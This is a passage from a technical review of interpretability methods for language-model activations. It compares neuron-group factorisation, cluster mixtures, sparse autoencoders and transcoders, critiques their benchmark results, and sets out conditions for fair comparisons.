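Shafran and colleagues add a sparsity step to each iteration. The step keeps the 1 percent of weights with the largest absolute values in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero. In Llama, each feature then has about 143 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. In GPT-2 Small, which has narrower layers, they keep 5 percent, or about 154 neurons. The step makes features easier to inspect and reduces the freedom described above. In the two-neuron example, allowing only one neuron per column leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), up to scale, as the only exact solution.

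The evidence for keeping only 1 percent of the neurons is mixed. Features with 1 percent steered Llama's output at least as well as those with 5 or 10 percent in every layer tested, but keeping 10 percent gave slightly better average scores for detecting concepts in four of six layers.

As with any weighted group of neurons, multiplying a column z of Z by W_V gives the feature's vector f in the residual stream:

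$$f = W_V z = \sum_j z_j v_j$$

In the three-neuron layer from the first section, neuron 1 has the output column (0, 1) and neuron 3 has (4, 0). A feature with weight 1 on neuron 1 and 0.5 on neuron 3 therefore adds (0, 1) + (2, 0) = (2, 1) to the stream. The layer's whole output for a token is approximately the sum of the features' vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient for that token.

### Do SNMF features detect what their labels describe?

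Shafran and colleagues tested SNMF on hidden activations from several layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 100, 200, 300 or 400 features per layer. For the input text, they took 20 random concepts from Neuronpedia, a public database of sparse autoencoder features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. These 200 sentences probably contain only a few thousand tokens.

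GPT-4o-mini labeled each feature by describing what the contexts with the largest coefficients in Y had in common. In Llama, one feature was labeled as the word "resonate", another as implementing or establishing something, and a third as historical documentation. For each label, GPT-4o-mini then wrote five new sentences that matched it and five on unrelated topics.

For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activation. The detection score is the natural log of the ratio of the average of these maximums for matching sentences to the average for unrelated ones. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the feature is, on average, equally similar to both kinds of sentence.

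More than 75 percent of the features had a positive score, whereas about 50 percent would if the labels were meaningless. The average scores are more convincing. In the six Llama layers for which the paper lists them, they ranged from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first. Scores generally rose with the number of features, but in layer 12 of Gemma they fell.

SNMF did about as well as or better than large public sparse autoencoders, and better than small ones trained on the same 200 sentences. The comparison with the public autoencoders is not fully direct, because they use the layer's output while SNMF uses its hidden activations. An SNMF feature has weights on only 1 percent of the neurons, so its similarity to unrelated sentences can be close to zero, and the score is high because it divides by this similarity. For the autoencoders, a shared offset in the layer's outputs could keep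 the similarity from getting so small.

### Do they change the output?

In the steering test, the researchers amplified one feature while the model continued the prompt "I think that". They used seven strengths, chosen to change the model's next-token probabilities by set amounts, and tried each feature with both signs because some features suppress a concept. They generated eight continuations for each combination of strength and sign, for a total of 112 texts per feature.

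GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the labelled concept, and again for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either rating is low. For example, ratings of 2 and 0.5 give 0.8, while an ordinary average would give 1.25. Each feature's result is its best score across the strengths and signs.

There were three kinds of baseline:

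- 100 random features from each public autoencoder, Gemma Scope for Gemma and Llama Scope for Llama.
- Autoencoders with 100 features, trained on the same sentences as SNMF.
- Difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation of 72 neutral sentences from the average of 72 sentences about the concept.

SNMF beat both kinds of autoencoder in every layer of Gemma and Llama that Shafran and colleagues tested, and it often matched or beat difference-in-means, the supervised method. Difference-in-means did worst in early layers. They suggest that token activations there still depend mostly on the individual words, so the average over a set of sentences includes a lot of unrelated material.

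The absolute scores were modest. In Llama, the average combined score was 0.10 out of 2 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23. Many features either expressed their concept weakly or made the text less fluent.

Choosing the best setting also favours lucky results. If a useless feature has a 5 percent chance of a good score at each setting, it has a 51 percent chance of at least one good score across 14 combinations of strength and sign. This affects every steered feature in the comparison, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the ranking. Choosing the setting on half of the texts and scoring the other half would avoid it.

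The baselines also have weaknesses. The small autoencoders were hard to train on so little text, and many of their features never activated, even though the researchers trained 252 of them and compared 2,520 checkpoints. SNMF's better results show that it works well with very little data, but they don't show whether it would still do better with more. The public autoencoders were trained on a broad range of text, so a random sample of their features may include many that have no clear effect after "I think that".

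In later layers, the researchers based each feature's label on the words that its output vector promotes or suppresses most. Steering with that vector tends to promote the same words, so the result partly follows from the labelling method. They labelled the other methods' features in these layers the same way, so again the ranking is more reliable than the scores. The automatic judge seems adequate, since its ratings of 50 examples had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings.

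SNMF's features performed competitively with a supervised method without separate training for each concept. That makes SNMF a strong candidate for a small study of one layer. Nobody knows yet whether it works with thousands of features. The main tests use at most 400 features, and Shafran and colleagues leave larger numbers to future work.

### The weekday neurons

Each feature is a list of neurons, so one can check which neurons related features share. Shafran and colleagues compared the strongest neurons in the features for the seven days of the week. All seven features shared a set of neurons that had little overlap with randomly chosen features. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays, and each day also had neurons of its own.

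They then amplified these sets in GPT-2 Large after the prompt "I think that" and measured the changes in logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any unchanged token by about 2.7.

| Amplified neurons | Change for the day itself | Range for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
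| Tuesday only | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | 2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Friday only | 1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Sunday only | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. The neurons exclusive to one day mostly raised that day's logit and lowered the others, though Thursday's neurons also slightly raised the logit for Wednesday, and Saturday's neurons raised the logit for Sunday. Tuesday's neurons barely raised the logit for Tuesday and mainly lowered those for the other days.

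This is the study's best evidence that groups of neurons work as units, because the pattern of effects matches the pattern of shared neurons. A method that assigned each neuron to only one group could place a shared neuron with at most one of the seven days. The results would be stronger if the study had included a comparison to random neurons and tested other families of concepts. Weekdays are an unusually tidy set, and earlier work had already found that GPT-2 represents them in a circle.

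### Merging features into broader ones

Repeating the factorisation with fewer features produces a hierarchy. The first round gives A ≈ Z₀Y₀. The second factorises Z₀ into Z₁Y₁, so A ≈ Z₁Y₁Y₀. Each column of Z₁ is a broader pattern that several of the original features share. After the last round, the method adjusts all the matrices together to fit A as closely as possible.

Shafran and colleagues used 200 sentences about units of time to find features in GPT-2 Small, reducing the number of features from 400 to 200, then 100, then 50. Features for individual days merged into features for the middle and end of the week, and these merged into a single feature for days in general. Another feature responded to Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend".

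Any method that condenses 400 features into 50 has to merge some of them, so a few sensible merges are weak evidence of a hierarchy in the model. The researchers therefore ran a larger test with 873 sentences about everyday objects and their parts, using 500 features and then 200. They amplified each broad feature and its narrower features separately, then counted how many of each narrower feature's ten most promoted tokens were also among the broad feature's top 50.

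The share was 46 percent in Llama and 37 percent in Gemma, compared with 5 and 0 percent for randomly paired features. The narrower features promoted almost entirely different tokens from each other, so the broad features were not just copies of a single narrower feature.

The random comparison is too weak to support Shafran and colleagues' conclusion that the hierarchy is a property of the layer and not an artefact of the method. The second factorisation builds broad features to approximate the narrower ones, so the broad and narrow features will tend to share neurons and effects even if the grouping is arbitrary. A better control would repeat the whole procedure on a model with random weights, or on activations shuffled separately for each neuron.

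### Clusters with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, return to clustering tokens, but give each cluster its own set of directions. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical method from the 1990s, and apply it to the residual stream rather than to feed-forward hidden activations. The model assumes that an activation x in cluster k has the form

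$$x = \mu_k + L_k u + \varepsilon$$

Here μ_k is the cluster's centre, and the columns of L_k are a few directions in which its members vary. The vector u gives how far x lies along each direction, and ε is noise. The clusters are therefore elongated rather than round. The covariance, which describes a cluster's shape, is L_kL_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ contains the noise variance of each coordinate.

This changes which cluster an activation belongs to. Suppose cluster A is centred at (0, 0), with a variance of 26 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Cluster B is centred at (6, 3), with a variance of 1 along both axes. The point (5, 0) is at a squared distance of 25 from A's centre and 10 from B's, so k-means assigns it to B. But the point lies along the axis where A is widest, and if the clusters are equally common, it is about 18 times more likely to come from A than from B.

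The researchers trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clusters on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used k-means centroids as the starting centres, then adjusted all the parameters to maximise the likelihood of 100 million activations from the Pile. Each cluster had ten directions. The largest Llama mixture stores about 1.4 billion numbers for its centres and directions alone, so the method needs much more memory than k-means.

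Some clusters covered broad topics, such as film and television genres. Others were narrow, such as one for the token "National". Its centre promoted words like "Association" and "Museum", while its directions separated uses such as sports leagues, government committees and historic registers. Combining a centre with directions is a neat way to handle the single-word clusters that k-means often finds, because it keeps a word's uses together and still describes how they differ.

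The local directions also make clusters better at reconstructing activations. With the same number of clusters, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the mixtures. In all four layers, a mixture with 1,000 clusters did at least as well as k-means with 32,000, although it stores a third as many vectors. Public autoencoders usually had lower errors than the mixtures, but not in layer 8 of Llama, where even the smallest mixture had a much lower error.

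Shafran and colleagues then tested whether the mixture isolates variables that the model uses. For example, two inputs might name cities on different continents. If a method has found where the model stores the continent, copying that part of the activation from one input to the other should change the answer to match. In the multiple-choice task, the variable is the position of the correct answer. The scores for Gemma are percentages of successful interventions.

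| Variable | Public autoencoder | Mixture | Mixture, centres only | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Multiple-choice position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

The cluster centres were enough for facts about cities, but on the multiple-choice position task, removing the local directions cut accuracy from 80 to 39 percent. A single factor analyser, with the same number of directions as the mixture but no clusters, matched the mixture on facts about cities but reached only 35 percent on the multiple-choice task.

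The gap between the mixture and the autoencoder is harder to interpret, because the researchers trained new mixtures for this test on sentences from the benchmark itself, with 25 to 250 clusters, and reported the best settings, whereas the public autoencoders had learned from general text. Comparing the versions of the mixture is more informative, because they all learned from the same data.

For steering, the method moves an activation part of the way towards a cluster's centre:

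$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

On Gemma, the median score was about twice that of the public autoencoders. On Llama it was about a third higher overall, with layer 8 as an exception. Larger mixtures did not do consistently better. Telling the model in the prompt to discuss the concept worked better than any of the unsupervised methods. A large α also overwrites most of the original activation, the same drawback as the centroid substitutions in Qwen.

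A mixture of factor analysers assumes that each activation belongs to one cluster, whereas SNMF represents an activation as a combination of features. A 50 percent probability for each of two clusters means that the activation is equally likely to belong to either, not that it contains both. If a token combines two properties, one cluster's centre and directions have to describe the combination. As in leader clustering, every activation gets a cluster even if none fits, and Shafran and colleagues note that the reconstruction error is then high.

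The method would probably need changes for ReLU hidden activations, because it assumes that values vary smoothly around a centre, but most neurons in a ReLU layer are exactly zero on most tokens. SNMF is the more natural starting point for these activations.

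## Comparing clusters with neurons and sparse autoencoders

Clusters and neuron groups are alternatives to individual neurons and sparse autoencoder directions. The evidence so far suggests that clusters can detect concepts about as well as autoencoder features, and that individual neurons are a stronger baseline than they appeared to be in early studies. But most comparisons change other things besides the method, and these can matter more than the method does.

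### What the rivals compute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation x from a few learned directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* uses the form

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=M^{\top}c=\sum_i c_i f_i$$

The rows f_i of M are the directions, each of length 1, and the coefficient c_i is how strongly x uses direction i. A negative bias in b keeps a unit at zero until the activation points far enough in its direction. Training minimises

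$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i c_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises large or numerous coefficients. A larger α gives fewer active units and a worse fit.

Like SNMF, a sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a sum of directions with nonnegative coefficients. SNMF finds a token's coefficients by repeated updates, whereas an autoencoder computes them with one matrix product, which makes it practical to train on billions of activations and apply to new text immediately.

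The penalty can also create units for combinations of features. In the k-means example, both neurons fire when the activation is (4, 4). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild this activation with coefficients that add up to 8. The direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), can rebuild it alone with a coefficient of about 5.7. If many tokens have activations like this, the penalty favours a separate unit for the combination, even though the first two units already describe it. Unlike k-means, autoencoders don't need a unit for every combination, but they can still end up with many.

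A transcoder has the same architecture, but reproduces the feed-forward layer's output from its input h:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)\approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}})+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The feed-forward layer already has almost the same form as an autoencoder, with W_K as the encoder and W_V as the decoder. Ye and colleagues therefore treat the layer's neurons as the units of an autoencoder that has no error and needs no training.

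| Unit | Computed from | What the units together reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Layer input | Layer output, exactly |
| Feature of an SAE on hidden activations | Hidden activations | Hidden activations, approximately |
| Feature of an SAE on the output | Layer output | Layer output, approximately |
| Transcoder feature | Layer input | Layer output, approximately |
| K-means cluster | Whichever activations one clusters | The same activations, with one centroid per token |

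### An autoencoder with one active unit

If an autoencoder can use only one unit per token, it is nearly a clustering method. Rumbelow uses this connection to run the regions of Exemplar Partitioning through software written for autoencoders. For an activation a, the adapter picks one direction and rebuilds the activation from it:

$$j^*=\arg\max_j\,(a-\mu)\cdot b_j,\qquad \hat{a}=\mu+\max\big((a-\mu)\cdot b_{j^*},\,0\big)\,b_{j^*}$$

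Here μ is the centre of the data, and each b_j is a region's exemplar or mean, scaled to length 1. Because the b_j have equal length, the one with the largest dot product also has the highest cosine similarity, so choosing the active unit is the same as assigning the activation to its nearest region.

The one-unit autoencoder differs from k-means mainly because it multiplies the chosen direction by a coefficient. For example, with a centre of zero and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), it reconstructs the activation (5, 1) as (5, 0), using the first unit with a coefficient of 5, and the squared error is 1. It reconstructs (10, 2) as (10, 0), using the same unit with a coefficient of 10, and the squared error is 4. A k-means centroid at (4.5, 0.5) has a smaller squared error for (5, 1), 0.5, but a much larger one for (10, 2), 32.5. The autoencoder therefore forms groups that extend outwards from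 the centre, while k-means forms round ones. Scaling the activations to length 1 removes most of this difference.

In the factorisation A ≈ ZY, k-means puts a single 1 in each column of Y. The one-unit autoencoder allows one nonnegative number of any size per column, and an ordinary autoencoder allows many. The Gemma Scope autoencoders that Ye and colleagues tested use about 100 units per token on average.

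Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a method between these extremes. They wanted to list the kinds of steps that reasoning models take, such as checking an intermediate result or going back to try something else. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained autoencoders with only 5 to 50 units, few of which could be active at once. They describe this as a subspace clustering method.

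Small dictionaries also seem to be more reproducible. Venhoff and colleagues retrained an autoencoder with 15 units five times from different random starts, using layer 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model. On average, 93.3 percent of the units in one run matched a unit in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7. They contrast this with the roughly 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose reported for large autoencoders. Averaging over sentences may also have helped by removing much of the variation between tokens, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from dictionary size.

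### Early tests on feed-forward activations

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the hidden activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They used 8 billion activations and studied one autoencoder with 4,096 features in detail. The features and neurons came from the same place in the same layer, which is still rare in such comparisons.

One author scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. Top examples can make a polysemantic neuron seem to have one meaning, because its other uses may produce weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across the range. This author scored 412 of these intervals from 162 units, considering how specific the explanation was and whether it fitted both the examples and the unit's effect on the output. Scores above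 8 meant, roughly, that a unit was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the author could not form a hypothesis.

Features also scored higher than neurons in automatic tests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to predict which tokens the unit makes more likely. Its predictions were right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

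The autoencoder also found properties that no neuron tracked closely. One feature responded to Hebrew text, but the neuron with the most similar activity had a correlation of only 0.1 with it. A search for neurons with Hebrew script among their top examples found none.

The averages leave out some of the autoencoder's failures. Of its 4,096 features, 168 were dead (they never fired on 100 million examples), and 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The analysis excluded both groups, which make up about 11 percent of the dictionary. Their exclusion cannot explain the 12-point gap between the medians.

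Dead features were a bigger problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which appeared the same year. Its experiments used two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and mostly studied the residual stream. On feed-forward activations, many features were more interpretable than neurons, but in some dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to score. The early layers were an exception. Using separate matrices for the encoder and decoder kept more features alive.

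The study also compared autoencoders with two older methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. In the triangle example, where two neurons represent three features, PCA could return at most two directions. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the values least resemble a bell curve. This suits sparse features, since the values of a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large are far from a bell curve.

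GPT-4 described each unit from five text fragments on which the unit was highly active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the unit's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five on which the unit was highly active and five chosen at random. The unit's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Scores for the first five features of one residual-stream dictionary ranged from −0.11, for a feature described as "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a feature that mainly responds to the number 5.

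In the residual stream of Pythia-70M, autoencoder features scored much better than PCA, ICA, random directions and single coordinates in the early layers. They scored about the same as ICA in layer 4 and barely better in the last layer. ICA had less data, about 4 million activations for the residual stream and 1 million for feed-forward layers, because it converged slowly. An autoencoder unit has the advantage of a bias that filters out weak activations, but a separate test ruled this out as the cause of the better scores.

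Changing α gave a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend to indicate the right setting. According to the study, this is some evidence that no single decomposition is correct. Choosing k for k-means on BERT raised the same difficulty.

### Plain neurons against modern autoencoders

Later training methods have mostly solved the problem of dead features. Ye and colleagues found that 98.8 percent of the features in a public Gemma Scope autoencoder fired at least once in 4 million tokens. They mainly asked whether such features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons.

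The comparison covered all layers of five models and used SAEBench, a collection of automatic tests for autoencoders. The autoencoders were trained on the output of the feed-forward layer rather than on the neurons' activations. The results below are for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. "Ten strongest neurons" means that all but ten neurons were set to zero at each token.

| Units | Automatic explanation | Sparse probing | Absorption (lower is better) |
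|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Neurons of a random model | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

For automatic explanation, GPT-4o described each unit and used the description to label 14 texts as active or inactive. The absolute scores mean little, because if two of the 14 texts are active, as Ye and colleagues describe, always answering "inactive" would score 0.86, higher than any row in the table.

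The scores are more informative when compared with the random model's. The autoencoder scored 0.10 higher than the random model and the neurons only 0.03 higher, so the autoencoder's advantage is larger than the raw scores suggest. But keeping only the ten strongest neurons closes most of the gap between neurons and the autoencoder without any training. Many weak activations seem to make neurons hard to explain, although the ten strongest neurons account for only 16 percent of the variance in the layer's output. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The autoencoder scored 0.82, the ten strongest neurons 0.81, neurons without this restriction 0.75 and the random model 0.66. The error ranges are wide, at about ±0.25, so the agreement between the two models is more convincing than either result alone.

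In sparse probing, the test from the first section, a classifier predicts properties such as sentiment. A random model does almost as well on this test as a trained one. The autoencoder and the transcoder scored only slightly higher than plain neurons.

Absorption occurs when a general unit, such as one for words that begin with S, fails to fire on some of those words because a more specific unit fires instead. Ye and colleagues count the neurons' near-perfect absorption score as an advantage. But the random model scored almost as well, so low absorption doesn't show that the units are meaningful. A set of units can avoid absorption simply because it contains no general units.

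The autoencoder was better than neurons at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, scoring 0.17 compared with 0.04. Ye and colleagues warn that this score varies greatly with the number of units removed.

One of the authors also categorized 50 randomly chosen units from each method, in mixed order and without knowing which method each unit came from. The author read the ten texts that activated each unit most and chose one of three categories. These included "superficial", for patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark, and "conceptual", for topics, sentiment and other ideas that span several tokens.

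| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

In the reading, almost the same share of neurons and autoencoder features were interpretable, but 50 units per method are too few to rule out a difference. The 95 percent range for the difference runs from about 16 percentage points in favour of neurons to 20 in favour of the autoencoder. The transcoder's advantage over neurons is unlikely to be due to chance, though most of it comes from superficial features.

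The blinding may also have been incomplete. In a second task, an annotator who had studied some labelled examples correctly identified 86 percent of the neurons, because their activations tended to be small and uneven. The annotator identified the other three methods correctly only 13 to 28 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Ye and colleagues' result contrasts sharply with that of Bricken and colleagues, but the two studies also differ in almost every other way. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer model, an autoencoder on the hidden activations, and examples from the whole range of activation. Ye and colleagues used a larger model with gated layers, an autoencoder on the output, and only the top examples. They also counted a unit as active only when its value was positive, which excludes texts where a gated neuron has a negative value and subtracts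 its column. Their results are a good reason to include neurons in every comparison, but they don't show that autoencoders add nothing.

### Clusters as concept detectors

The best published score for clusters against autoencoders comes from AxBench, a benchmark of how well a method detects a named concept in text. Rumbelow ran Exemplar Partitioning on the residual stream at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-2B-it, so the result does not directly concern feed-forward activations.

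AxBench has 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". Each concept has 144 texts for building or choosing a detector and another 72 for testing it. Half the texts in each set contain the concept. Rumbelow scored a text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and a region's mean or exemplar. For each concept, Rumbelow chose the region that best separated the first 144 texts as the detector.

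The measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive text a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two positive texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative texts score 0.5 and 0.1. The positive text scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Rumbelow took the results for the other methods from the benchmark's published leaderboard.

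| Method | Use of the 144 labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Builds a direction | 0.946 |
| Linear probe | Builds a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, region means | Chooses among 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Trains a classifier | 0.931 |
| Prompting with the concept | None | 0.921 |
| Autoencoder, best feature | Chooses among about 16,000 features | 0.911 |
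| Exemplar Partitioning, exemplars | Chooses among 5,796 regions | 0.832 |
| Autoencoder, feature paired with the concept | None | 0.755 |

A bag of words uses only the words in a text, not the model's activations. It scores 0.931, so vocabulary alone is enough to solve most of the benchmark. A region that scores 0.937 may represent the idea of debugging, or it may respond to words such as "debug" and "error". The benchmark cannot distinguish these possibilities well, so its scores are better evidence that regions are useful detectors than that they match concepts in the model.

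The results for small dictionaries support the same conclusion. With only 226 regions, Exemplar Partitioning scored 0.889 on 500 concepts, although many concepts must have shared a region as their detector. A region for programming in general could score well on "debugging" if few of the negative texts were about programming.

The concepts came from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so the autoencoder has a feature for every concept on the list. This helped the autoencoder less than one might expect. The feature paired with each concept scored only 0.755, and choosing another feature with the help of the labelled texts raised the score to 0.911. Many of the descriptions must therefore have been poor guides to what their features detect. The improvement of 0.156 from choosing with labels is six times the difference of 0.026 between regions and autoencoder features.

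That smaller difference also depends on choices that favour the regions. Rumbelow tested five dictionary sizes with two types of representative, and 0.937 is the best of the ten results. With region means, the scores ranged from 0.889 to 0.937, and four of the five were higher than the autoencoder's 0.911. With exemplars, only the largest dictionary's score was higher, at 0.914. Rumbelow also built the regions from the instruction-tuned model, whereas she describes the Gemma Scope autoencoders as trained on the base model and different text.

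An exemplar is a single activation, so it includes details of its token and context that the region's other members do not share. Averaging removes much of this detail, which probably explains why means make better detectors. With either representative, the score ignores the region's boundaries, so the detector is a direction and AxBench does not test whether the boundaries are well placed.

### How much information a region keeps

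Sparse probing tests the regions more directly. Rumbelow used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and described each text by the share of its tokens in each region. A linear classifier then predicted properties such as topic, sentiment or programming language from these shares. For comparison, another classifier used the average of the full activations.

| Regions | Accuracy relative to full activations |
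|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

This is a lot of information to keep, considering that 203 regions reduce each token's 2,304 numbers to a single label. However, the percentages overstate how much the method keeps, because they include the accuracy that guessing would reach. Accuracy was 0.786 with 203 regions and 0.959 with the full activations. If guessing gives 0.5, the regions keep about 62 percent of the improvement over guessing, and the largest dictionary keeps about 80 percent.

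With only one region, the classifier scored 0.641, compared with 0.652 for the best single coordinate of the residual stream. This comparison is weak because the stream's axes are arbitrary. The scores also can't be compared with Ye and colleagues' probing results, which come from feed-forward activations in a different layer.

The clearest advantage of regions is that they take far fewer tokens to build. Building the 5,796 regions for AxBench took 3.6 million tokens, whereas training the Gemma Scope autoencoder took 4 billion, about 1,100 times as many. The difference in computation may not be the same, because the two methods do different work for each token. This advantage matters a great deal when no public autoencoder exists, as with a new model, an unusual layer or a specialised corpus, but hardly matters to someone who can download a suitable one.

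### Do different methods find the same units?

So far, the overlap between the units found by different methods is modest. If two very different methods found the same units, that would be some evidence that the units reflect the model's structure rather than the methods' assumptions.

Rumbelow compared regions with the 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope autoencoder for the residual stream at layer 12. For each region's direction and each feature, she listed up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens. She measured the overlap between two lists as twice the number of shared tokens divided by the lists' total length, so two lists of 100 that share 50 tokens have an overlap of 0.5. In the dictionary with 203 regions, the average overlap between a region and its best match was 0.34, and about one region in five had a match above 0.5. Even with 20,295 regions, only 6.7 percent of the autoencoder's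 features had a matching region above 0.5.

Two methods can find the same concept and still overlap little on this measure. Bricken and colleagues report a dictionary with over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. A single region for "the" could share only a few top tokens with each. The results therefore show that the methods divide the activations differently, but not that either misses concepts the other finds.

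Ye and colleagues compared neurons with transcoder features in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B by measuring the cosine between the vectors that each neuron and each feature adds to the residual stream. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Only 5.7 percent of neurons had a transcoder feature with a cosine above 0.9, and 41 percent had none above 0.3. Among transcoder features, 66 percent had no neuron with a cosine above 0.3.

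Ye and colleagues then read samples of the neurons and transcoder features. Of those that matched, 32 percent were conceptual, compared with 16 percent of the unmatched neurons and 28 percent of the unmatched transcoder features. The transcoder may have separated the mixed uses of neurons into simpler features, or it may have created features that the layer does not use. Ye and colleagues say that their analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

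A different kind of cluster gives a higher overlap. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities, meaning how strongly the attention heads of Pythia-14M respond when one of those tokens becomes slightly more common in the training data. The 510 clusters included left brackets in functions, words such as "thus" and "therefore", and the exponent 2 in mathematics.

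Half of the clusters matched a feature of autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, a larger model. Gordon and colleagues take this as evidence that both methods recover similar structure. But the clusters do not use activations, and both models learned from similar text. Gordon and colleagues theorize that clusters form around strong patterns in the data, so some of the agreement may come from the text itself.

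Any overlap between methods should also be compared with the overlap between two runs of the same method. If two large autoencoders with different random starts share only about 30 percent of their features, clusters are unlikely to match either of them much better.

### What a fair comparison requires

First, all methods must use activations from the same layer and the same place within it. Neither the comparison of SNMF with public autoencoders nor Ye and colleagues' comparison of neurons with autoencoders meets this requirement.

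The number of units and the training text should also match. A larger dictionary has more units to choose from, and they tend to be more specific. For example, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) in an autoencoder with 512 features, and three in one with 4,096. It is best to count only units that fire and report how many do not. Where the number of units can't match, testing each method at several sizes shows whether the ranking depends on size.

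A method can use labels to build a detector, use them to choose one from a dictionary, or not use them at all. Comparing methods that use labels differently mostly measures the value of the labels. On AxBench, for example, a change in how labels were used raised the autoencoder's score from 0.755 to 0.911. If each method has several settings, the setting should be chosen on data separate from the final test data.

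Examples should come from the same depth in each unit's activation range, but those in the Qwen decoy test did not. One can do this by drawing the same fraction of examples from each unit or by sampling evenly across its activation range.

The comparison should also include a baseline that uses only the text, such as a bag of words, and ideally another that uses a model with random weights. Bricken and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on a model with shuffled weights still produced many features for single tokens. A method that can't beat these baselines may be describing the text rather than what the model has learned.

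Ye and colleagues' blind reading of 50 units per method meets some of these conditions:

| Condition | What the study did | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer and place | Same layer, but hidden activations for neurons and the output for the autoencoder | Unclear |
| Matched units and data | 9,216 neurons and 16,384 autoencoder features | Autoencoder features can be more specific |
| Equal use of labels | No labels for either method | None |
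| Equal depth of examples | Top ten texts for every unit | Favours neurons |
| Baseline | No random units in the reading | Unknown number of chance patterns |

The share of a unit's activations that the examples cover could make a large difference. The texts came from 200 million tokens. If an autoencoder uses 100 of its 16,384 features on an average token, a typical feature fires on about 1.2 million of those tokens. A gated neuron that is positive half the time fires on 100 million, so its top ten examples cover a share about 80 times smaller. A neuron with several uses could easily look consistent in such a small sample.

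A better test would be to train an autoencoder with 9,216 features on the hidden activations of layer 13 and run k-means on the same tokens with the same number of clusters. Two readers would judge examples from the whole range of each unit, mixed with examples from units in a model with random weights. They would need to judge about 330 units per method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in the share of interpretable units. Nobody seems to have published such a test for clusters of a whole feed-forward layer. The closest is Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment on the contexts of single neurons, in which k-means performed about as well as a transcoder.

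## Testing whether a unit means what its label says

A label such as "weekday names" may describe only the most typical members of a cluster, be accurate only for the text used to form the cluster, or name a property that the model never uses. Each of these errors needs a different test, and a hypothetical cluster can illustrate all three tests.

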